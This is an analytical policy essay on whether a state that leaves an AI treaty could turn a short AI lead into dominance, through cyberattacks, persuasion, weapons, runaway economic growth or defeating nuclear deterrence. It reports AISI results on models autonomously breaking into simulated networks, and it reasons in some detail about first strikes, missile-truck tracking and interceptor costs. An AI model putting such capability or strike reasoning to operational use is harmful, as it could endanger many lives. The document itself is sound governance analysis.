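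Inspections can't stop a state from leaving openly, so a treaty meant to reduce the chips available for a sprint would have to keep many of them outside the state's territory from the start, rather than rely on the state to surrender them when it left. Suppose a country used 100,000 H100s but kept 90,000 of them abroad under international control. With chips running at half speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take almost eight months on the remaining 10,000, compared with a little over three weeks on all 100,000.

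*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, leaves open whether countries would need to centralise their chips internationally, and what might persuade them to do it. They would have good reasons to refuse, because a host government could seize the chips for its own sprint, and a country whose hospitals and banks relied on foreign data centres would have to trust someone else not to switch those data centres off.

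## How quickly could better AI become economic or military power?

At the end of a six-month sprint, a state might have far better AI than anyone else but much the same ships, factories and soldiers as before. To dominate other countries, it would have to use the AI to change something outside its data centres. The table lists the main ways to do this, fastest first. The times are rough judgements.

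| Route | What the state needs besides the AI | Time to a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A way into the rival's networks | Days to months |
| Persuasion | An audience it can reach | Weeks to months |
| Intelligence and planning | Data, and commanders who trust the results | Weeks to months |
| New weapons | Tests, factories and trained crews | Months for software and cheap drones, years for aircraft or ships |
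| Economic dominance | Robots, energy and raw materials | Years, unless factories can multiply within weeks |

### Breaking into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks and measures how often a model can take one over without human help. The first four results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The last three come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test so far, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives their run counts.

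| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

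The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network. AISI thinks it would take a human expert 20 hours. Zero Energy has much stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the test, which took five months to build, lasted just over five hours.

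Cost would hardly limit a government that wanted to use such a model. A typical run costs $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, one attempt on each of 10,000 networks would cost about $1.7 million.

GPT-5.6 Sol always failed Zero Energy and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, always succeeded, but a single test can exaggerate how decisive a small AI lead could be in cyberspace. One model may fall just short of what the test requires and the other just exceed it. The gap was smaller on a broader set of tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

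AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete four times out of five. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the length would grow about 2.4-fold over a six-month head start. The next two models AISI reported on did considerably better than the trend.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based the rating partly on tests in which Astra broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, however,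 reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, though the two companies may have used different standards.

### From one network to a whole country

None of this shows that AI could disable a major power. In the Zero Energy test, no security staff were watching for intruders, and OpenAI's safeguards were off. A mistake in the setup also let the models start deeper inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may still have been more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks its results understate what the models can do.

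After breaking into a network, an attacker also has to shut down the systems it controls and keep them down. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Engineers restored power within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. To disable a country the size of China or the United States, an attacker would have to shut down thousands of different systems at roughly the same time and then prevent repairs. AI could shorten the months of preparation and run many attacks at once. Keeping the systems down for long would be harder, unless the attacks destroyed equipment that takes a long time to replace.

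Smaller attacks could still do a lot of harm. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). A sprinting state could use such attacks to delay its rivals' AI projects, which might help it more than causing a blackout.

A treaty would probably make rivals harder to attack, because defenders could spend years using the permitted models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The sprinting state would then gain mainly from flaws that only its newer models could find and from older flaws that defenders had not fixed. Even rivals without a leading AI industry might have good models, since AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

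### Persuasion, intelligence and planning

A state could also use its AI to influence people in other countries, for example by convincing them that the sprint was harmless while their governments debated whether to respond. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025 on experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Special training made some models up to 51 per cent more persuasive on political questions but also less accurate.

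Those people had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A government that feared foreign persuasion could block the service, as China already does with most foreign chatbots. Public opinion also affects policy slowly, often only at the next election. Persuasion could therefore give the sprinting state some time, but it probably could not force a frightened rival to submit by itself.

Better intelligence gathering could be more valuable. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that recent discoveries by frontier AI companies pose a significant threat to the encryption that protects sensitive information, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. If a sprint produced a way to break older encryption, the state could read the messages of every government that still used it, including messages the state had recorded years earlier.

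An advantage of this kind can disappear suddenly. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read German submarines' radio messages for much of 1941. In February 1942, Germany added a fourth rotor to the submarines' cipher machines, and the British could not read the messages again until December. Germany made this change without having discovered that the British were reading its messages. A country that suspected its rival of having much better AI would have far more reason to change its methods or send its most important orders by courier.

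Military planners could use the AI to choose targets, predict a rival's moves and get supplies to the right place. This might make the armed forces considerably more effective with the equipment they already had, but it could not make up for a severe shortage of ships or ammunition.

### A wonder weapon

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND put "wonder weapons" first in a 2025 list of national-security problems that advanced AI might cause. These are weapons that would appear suddenly and give a decisive advantage to whoever gets them first. One of their examples is AI so good at exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that a single cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. New physical weapons might also give a decisive advantage if millions of AI systems could do decades of military research in months.

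The Gulf War of 1991 shows what a technological lead of decades can do. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world and months to dig in. The American-led coalition had guided bombs, stealth aircraft and much better sensors, and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If AI made weapons research 50 times faster, a six-month head start would equal 25 years of research at the ordinary pace, about the size of the coalition's lead.

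But the coalition had those weapons in service, in large numbers, with trained crews. The F-117, the stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad, was an unusually quick programme:

- 1975: Lockheed begins design work
- December 1977: a small prototype flies
- November 1978: the US Air Force orders the full aircraft
- June 1981: the first F-117 flies
- October 1983: the first squadron is ready
- 1990: Lockheed delivers the last of 59 aircraft.

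Even if AI had reduced the work before the November 1978 order to a single afternoon, the Air Force would still have waited almost five years for its first squadron. For those five years to fit into a six-month head start, everything after the order would have had to go ten times faster, including building the tools, making the parts, flying the tests and training the pilots.

AI could speed up some of this by reducing the number of test flights through better simulations, running factories more efficiently, and training pilots in simulators. But a new material still has to survive real heat and stress, and some faults tend to show up only after months of use. A weapon meant to disarm a nuclear rival is even harder to test because, as James Fearon argues in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), nobody could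 rehearse such an attack under real conditions.

Armies also have to learn how to use what they have. In 1940, France had about as many tanks as Germany, and some French tanks had thicker armour and better guns. Germany concentrated its tanks in fast-moving divisions and gave them radios, and it defeated France in six weeks.

New weapons arrive much sooner if they use parts that are already in mass production. Ukraine made around two million drones in 2024 by its government's count, more than twice as many as the year before, and its engineers often changed designs within weeks. A sprinting state could similarly put better software into drones and missiles it already owned. This is probably the most it could do with physical weapons during a head start of a few months. The state could win battles this way, especially against a weaker neighbour, but a large rival would have its own drones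 and would learn quickly from the first attacks.

### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson of Forethought has explored how one country could dominate the others without attacking them. If its economy grew until it accounted for nearly all of the world's output, other countries would have little power to resist it.

His main argument is that growth could become *superexponential*, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. Today a country that produces more can't quickly create more workers. Once AI and robots can do all human work, it can use its output to build more robots, which then produce more output and more robots. A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one, and its lead widens.

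Suppose one country's economy is 50 per cent larger than another's. If both grow at 3 per cent a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead, but the gap in output widens. When output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

A six-month lead would give one of two otherwise equal economies 99 per cent of their combined output only if each economy's output doubled about every four weeks.

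Davidson's own estimate is that factories, robots and other physical capital would take around a year to double soon after AI could do all human work. He thinks they might eventually double within weeks, at the limits of technology. The difference matters a great deal for a country like the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output:

| Time for output to double | Growth in six months | Time to match everyone else, if they stand still |
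|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 times | 19 months |
| Three months | 4 times | nearly 5 months |
| One month | 64 times | about 7 weeks |

These times start when the robots are ready to take over, so they exclude the time a country would need to build enough robots to start the process. In one of Davidson's examples, a company starts with $1 trillion of capital that doubles every month. After nine months, it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson first thought growth this fast was unlikely to come soon after AI reached human level, but he later judged it more plausible because a software intelligence explosion might by then have produced far better AI to design the robots.

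### Trade, copying and space

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with one another can grow as one large economy. If the United States produced a quarter of the world's output and everyone had similar AI, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country or group of allies would need more than half the world's output to outgrow the rest. A state that broke a treaty and came under sanctions would face such a bloc, though the bloc's AI would be worse as long as its members kept to the treaty.

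Better AI might raise one country's share of world output above half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of world output. But Britain's rise took four centuries, during which it also built an empire.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output at first. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level in every country while each learns to make what it used to import. A country that produces more than half of the world's output might accept that loss if it expected to recover within months. But in a short sprint, recovery could take up most of the head start.

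The objection he finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The leader's companies would have strong reasons to help them. For example, American companies could make a lot of money selling AI that shows German workers how to build advanced robots, but the factories and the robots would be in Germany. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to ban many of these sales. A sprinting government might well do so, since it would already be keeping its best model secret.

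Davidson's second argument is that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody has claimed, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, for example, and the country could try to claim most of the rest. But a country with 60 per cent of the world's output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, unless being first let it take more than its share. Space is therefore more likely to preserve a country's dominance than to create it. Building an industry there would also take much longer than a few months.

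He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies, led by the United States, extending today's controls on AI chips.

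In their 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo was more confident. He argued that in a very fast takeoff, even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But he conceded that the United States would probably catch up with Israel because it has so many more chips. Davidson thought other countries could catch up more generally if software progress slowed and industry then took many years to grow. Kokotajlo agreed that this was possible, but he expected software progress and industrial growth to overlap. He thought that by the time a rival had closed a six-month gap in AI, the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity.

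Nobody has seen either kind of growth, so the disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. After a treaty exit, though, other countries would have good reasons to cut off trade or attack, and Kokotajlo's argument assumes they do neither.

### Inventing it or using it widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first to invent a technology decides which country becomes most powerful. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power only as they spread through a whole economy, which usually takes decades. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest industrial power. Ding credits this largely to the many ordinary engineers who spread new machinery through American industry.

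Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that there is no race to win, because AI has no finish line and knowledge of how to build it leaks quickly. They accept that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and advanced lithography machines, last for decades, but these depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. They think a country could win a lasting victory only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission.

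They also doubt that self-improving AI would change this, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. But much of their evidence about leaks comes from companies that published their research or sold access to their models, so it applies less to a secret sprint.

Even urgent changes can take years to spread. Replacing vulnerable encryption requires no new invention, and about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already uses a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers, according to LBC. But large organisations also have to replace the older encryption in their internal systems, and the NCSC's target for finishing is January 2031. A more capable AI could rewrite much of the software, but people would still have to test it and decide when it was safe to switch.

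However, a state trying to exploit a short AI lead need not wait for its whole economy to adopt AI. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb without any American business adopting nuclear technology. A government could give its best model to a few hundred hackers and weapons designers and order the army to use the results. Ding's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a short lead could bring economic dominance than against the claim that it could enable a sudden cyberattack.

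The treaty might also speed up adoption. If hospitals, banks and ministries had spent years using the permitted models, many could switch to a better one with little new software or training. This would help the sprinting state turn its new AI into economic gains sooner, but it would help rivals just as much if they stole the model or built their own.

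## Would nuclear weapons still protect the states left behind?

A state that left the treaty and raced ahead in AI might have better hackers, drones and factories than anyone else, but its largest rivals would still have nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment make this comparison in *Foreign Affairs*, and argue that AI could bring dominance over a nuclear-armed rival only by taking away its ability to retaliate (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, 2025).

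*Second-strike capability* is the power to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a first strike. It limits what a stronger state can demand. A weaker state might accept worse terms of trade, since nobody would fight a nuclear war over tariffs. But it might risk nuclear war rather than give up its territory or its government, and the stronger state would then have to decide whether the gain was worth risking its own cities. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that such contests depend less on which side is stronger than on which side is willing to take the greater risk.

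A state could defeat a rival's second strike in three ways. It could destroy the whole arsenal before anyone launches it, which strategists call a *splendid first strike*. It could cut the command and communications networks that carry the order to fire. Or it could shoot down whatever missiles survive.

Some people expect AI to make this possible soon. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive and that the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation gives a more detailed argument with a longer timeline. He thinks AI could make a combination of the three methods affordable by the mid-2030s.

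### Finding every submarine

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Sound travels farther, but the water distorts it, shipping is making the oceans noisier, and engineers design the submarines to be quiet. In 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

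AI might find submarines by combining faint clues from many instruments. Sonar picks up sound, magnetic detectors pick up the disturbance from a steel hull, and satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work reliably. Today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters that the rival patrols. The rival could also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

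The attacker would need to find every submarine at the same time, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If it had a 95 per cent chance of tracking each of ten submarines, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of tracking all ten. If the chance for each were 99 per cent, the chance of tracking all ten would be 90 per cent. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a flaw in the detection method could cause the attacker to miss the whole fleet.

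Submarines have not always been so safe. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the US advantage was never large enough for a splendid first strike. But Pimpale notes that many Americans in the 1980s believed their country was close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

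If someone did discover a way to detect submarines, navies could not quickly replace them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. In a scenario from an OpenAI paper, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners had expected by the time the last of these submarines retired. At the same speed, a six-month head start would bring only five years of progress, and the leading state would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

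### Trucks and silos

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges or netting and move at night or under cloud. AI is well suited to finding them. Photographs from military parades show what the trucks look like, and the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. The attacker could bombard the whole area around a truck with nuclear warheads, so AI would help by narrowing that area even if it could not find the truck's exact position.

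But the truck keeps moving after the satellite has seen it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that an attacker would have to pass the location to its weapons and wait for them to arrive. A truck driving at 40 km an hour could be anywhere within 20 km after a 30-minute missile flight, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A ten-minute flight would reduce the area to about 140 square kilometres. Driving twice as fast would make either area four times as large. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list several cheap countermeasures, none of which requires good AI, including driving faster, hanging netting over roads and using decoy trucks.

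Pimpale's longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, follows the contest further. The attacker launches radar satellites, so the defender covers remote roads with metal mesh and fabric, which takes weeks to months. The attacker then launches satellites that detect exhaust gas, and the defender has to seal and ventilate its tunnels or switch to electric trucks. By then the trucks have lost much of their value, which came from using ordinary roads cheaply.

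In peacetime, Russia and China keep their missile trucks in garrisons, where a surprise attack could easily destroy them. Pimpale therefore thinks a first strike is most feasible when nobody expects one. Openly leaving the treaty would give every nuclear-armed rival a reason to disperse its trucks and send more submarines to sea that week.

Silos can't be hidden or moved, but they are hard to destroy without an almost direct hit, and crews can fire their missiles very quickly. A government could therefore launch the missiles before the attacker's warheads landed, a policy called *launch on warning*. An attacker might prevent this by firing from submarines near the coast. Pimpale estimates that missiles on low trajectories could cover 2,000 km in ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response.

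More accurate missiles could also make leaders less reluctant to attack. A 1986 study that Pimpale cites estimated that half-megaton warheads aimed at American silos would cause between 2.2 and 14.9 million deaths from fallout. If half of an attacker's warheads landed within 10 to 15 metres of their targets, a 0.3-kiloton warhead would be enough to destroy a silo. Pimpale thinks deaths might then be in the tens of thousands.

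### Cutting the chain of command

A government can't order retaliation if it doesn't know about an attack or can't reach its forces. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including radars, command posts, radio links and satellites that detect missile launches. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network, and recent models can break into well-protected simulated networks. But nuclear states run several networks in parallel with different software, and parts of them may not be digital. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

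An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time before using its access. A rival that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

Cutting communications also doesn't guarantee that nobody will retaliate. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to get a launch order through even if its leaders were dead, though Horowitz notes that accounts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. A cyberattack might still delay the response long enough for missiles to reach the silos and trucks. Pimpale thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely and expects AI to be more useful for causing confusion and delay.

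### Why 95 per cent might not be enough

80,000 Hours argues in its interview summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), that even a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would fail. If a rival had 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025, 30 would survive, enough to destroy many of the attacker's largest cities.

Nuclear strategists disagree about how much such partial success is worth. Most academics think that an attacker who can't destroy nearly everything gains very little. The other view, *damage limitation*, holds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and it has long guided American policy. Winter-Levy regards this as a political question, since no one can calculate how much damage a particular leader would accept.

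A 95 per cent chance of destroying the entire arsenal would be a different matter. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain that would make an attack worthwhile:

minimum gain = (up-front cost + (1 − π) × harm from retaliation) ÷ π

Here π is the probability that the attack prevents any retaliation. Leaving out the up-front cost, for an attack to be worthwhile the gain must be at least nine times the harm if π is 10 per cent, equal to it if π is 50 per cent, and a nineteenth of it if π is 95 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, if retaliation would kill 100 million people, a leader would have to think dominance worth about five million lives. Most leaders would presumably refuse to attack, but one who expected the rival to attack first might not.

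No leader would know π, however. As Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out, nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. Testing malware on a rival's nuclear network could start the war, and a simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of its rival's most secret systems. If a simulation gives a 95 per cent chance of success, but there is a one in four chance that it has missed something that would ruin the attack, the real chance is about 71 per cent. The minimum gain then rises from a nineteenth of the harm to about two-fifths.

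Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this strongly enough to fire hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. The rival could also use AI to create doubt. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine".

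### If interceptors became cheaper than missiles

Pimpale agrees that a first strike would fail today, but he thinks a successful one is physically possible. An attacker would have to meet six requirements at once: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept the surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He argues that the technology for most of this already exists, but that nobody can afford enough of it.

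His main tool is the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A country that tries to protect itself with interceptors will lose, because its rival can add missiles for a tenth of the money. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival, without comparable AI, still pays $1 million for a missile, the defender gains the tenfold advantage.

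The table shows the cost of stopping 100 extra missiles, which cost the rival $100 million. The first and third rows use Pimpale's prices, while the other two test his assumptions.

| Price of an interceptor | Interceptors for each missile | Cost of stopping 100 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | $1 billion |
| $1 million | 1 | $100 million |
| $100,000 | 1 | $10 million |
| $100,000 | 50 | $500 million |

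The example depends on a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts that AI will make military hardware in general about ten times cheaper, which would only bring the two sides level. In the longer essay, he estimates that the price of a ground-based interceptor could fall from about $70 million to $3 million, a factor of 23.

Pimpale is optimistic because much of the cost of aerospace hardware is intellectual work. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of making the products would have to fall three- to fivefold as well. Pimpale thinks it could, because much of the cost of components is intellectual work too. A star tracker, which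 measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for research and testing, but AI can't do all of the testing on a computer.

The last row of the table reflects a problem with interceptors in orbit. Pimpale proposes using about 100,000 of them, for roughly $20 billion in total, to hit missiles in the first minutes of flight, before they can release decoys. At any moment, most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth. If only one in 50 were close enough to help, stopping each extra missile launched from the same area would take 50 more interceptors, and the rival would have the advantage again. Pimpale acknowledges a version of this problem, in which a submarine that fired ten or more missiles in quick succession could exhaust the interceptors within reach.

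### Several leaky defences together

The attacker could combine methods, so no single one would have to work perfectly. The United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 per cent of them, but the interceptors would run out after 11 warheads. A defence of that size would be useless against a full Russian or Chinese attack, but a much larger one would only have to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

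Suppose a first strike destroys 95 per cent of 600 warheads, a cyberattack stops half of the remaining 30 from launching, and interceptors hit 90 per cent of those that do launch. On average, 1.5 warheads would get through. This combined effect is the best argument against relying on the 95 per cent figure alone. Even so, if each warhead's fate were independent of the others', there would be almost a four in five chance that at least one reached its target.

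According to Patell and Guest, Coates judges whether an advantage is decisive by the *expected* harm from retaliation, and doubts that powerful AI alone would be enough to pass this test. In the example, the first strike, the cyberattack and the interceptors all have to work as planned on the same day, without a full rehearsal. If the interceptors stopped only half of the missiles because the rival had better decoys than expected, seven or eight warheads would get through instead of one or two.

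### Years of building, months of lead

Pimpale estimates that a state could carry out a successful first strike two to five years after its AI lead became large enough. Building the missile defence alone would take three to five years, so a six-month head start would cover only a tenth to a sixth of that time.

Putting 100,000 interceptors into orbit would mean launching about 550 a day for six months, or almost 70 a day for four years. Pimpale admits that mass production depends on practical manufacturing knowledge that AI may not have, and that nobody could disguise such a large constellation. The rival would have years to add missiles, build decoys and keep more submarines at sea. He replies that the attacker's better AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. That would be true only while the capability gap lasted, so his argument makes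 a much stronger case that a lead of years would be dangerous than that a lead of months would be.

A state could shorten the process by building the hardware before it left the treaty, since a cap on AI training would not forbid radar satellites or interceptors. The United States is already working on both, and Pimpale expects the first of its new tracking satellites to go up in 2028. If a large constellation were in orbit by the time it left, the state would only need to develop better software to run the satellites. A treaty that limited AI but not missile defence or satellite surveillance would therefore let a state make a short AI lead more dangerous.

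### What a very fast takeoff could change

Some improvements need no new hardware. A sprinting state could use its AI to study the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects, and suddenly become much better at finding trucks and perhaps submarines. Winter-Levy points out that other governments might not notice this, whereas they would almost certainly notice thousands of new satellites. Of all the routes to a first strike, this one best fits a head start of a few months, especially if combined with a cyberattack. But the attacker would have almost no defence against any missile it failed to destroy.

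Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, even briefly, a first strike looks possible during that time. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence. Both think governments should take the possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely.

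Their confidence in submarines and mobile launchers depends mostly on research continuing at its ordinary pace. If AI made the relevant research 40 times faster, 20 years of work would take six months, and Stefanick's 20 years of safety would be much less reassuring. Winter-Levy replies that AI can't escape the laws of physics, and that armed forces would still have to test new systems, rewrite their plans and persuade a cautious leader. He does not claim to know how long that would take.

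Horowitz adds that people tend to trust a technology too much at first and may trust it too little after some failures. A sprinting state would be making nuclear decisions with AI that was only months old, and would have little experience of when it failed. Its leaders might believe in a submarine-tracking system that didn't work, or refuse to use one that did. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely, and finds reasonable arguments on both sides.

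### What the deterrent would not stop

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Some of the others, such as Germany and Japan, rely on an American promise to defend them. That promise would be less reassuring if the United States were the state that had left the treaty. If China had left instead, Japan would depend on an American president's willingness to risk American cities to protect Japanese ones. Most countries have no such promise. A state with much better AI might dominate many of them without facing any nuclear threat, though its advantage would not guarantee success. The United States was vastly stronger than the Taliban and still lost in Afghanistan after two decades.

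Nuclear weapons are also poor at deterring small attacks. A government would not destroy a foreign city, and probably bring about its own country's destruction, over stolen research, slowed data centres or an influenced election. The sprinting state could do all of these things while keeping each too small to make nuclear retaliation believable. Winter-Levy notes that states have had very mixed results using sanctions, propaganda or cyberattacks to force a nuclear-armed rival to give way on important matters. Much better AI might improve those results, but the sprinting state would have to guess how much its rival would tolerate before retaliating, and a mistake could be catastrophic.

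A deterrent can't prevent economic decline either. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991. If one country's economy outgrew all the others, in the way Tom Davidson describes, its rivals would never have an obvious moment to threaten war, because each year would be only a little worse than the last. The richer country could eventually afford the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes, which might leave its rivals' arsenals unable to protect them. This would take years, so a short head start could lead to it only if the lead kept growing.

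Still, one rival with a secure second strike is enough to keep a lead from being decisive, even if most other countries have to obey the leading state.

### Launching on a warning

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an essay that LawAI also published, see danger whether or not AI can defeat deterrence. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most human intellectual work.) The winner of the AI race will not rule the world if deterrence holds, but if AI can defeat it, the threatened states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

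The states left behind might risk an accidental or mistaken launch even if their weapons were safe from attack, because they would be acting on what they feared the leader's AI could do. A government that expected to lose its missiles in a first strike could decide to launch on warning of an attack. It could let commanders in the field fire without orders from the capital, in case a cyberattack cut them off. It could also keep its missile trucks moving fast and sending fewer signals. Each of these steps makes a first strike harder but an accidental or mistaken launch more likely.

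In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was wrong and reported a malfunction. A government that planned to fire within ten minutes would leave an officer in Petrov's position very little time to decide. AI might give leaders more time to think by recognising real launches sooner. But Horowitz warns that developers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones, and that officers might trust it too much to overrule it. He expects states to take fewer risks of this kind if they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive an attack.

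In September 2026, Kimball reported in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China were already upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they saw in their deterrents, including by deploying more strategic weapons. A sudden treaty exit would add to the pressure on them when nobody outside the departing state could tell how fast its AI was improving. The year's notice required by the draft treaty's *Article XV* would give rivals time to send submarines to sea and protect their command networks without readying their missiles for immediate launch.

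## Could other states restart their own programmes in time?

After one state breaks out, the others' AI does not start improving again until they have noticed the breakout, decided to respond, moved chips off permitted work and begun training. If the state that broke out had been behind, the others' response window is the time it needs to catch up minus these delays. For example, if it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, and the leader takes one month to notice, two to decide and three to restart, the leader has six months to spare.

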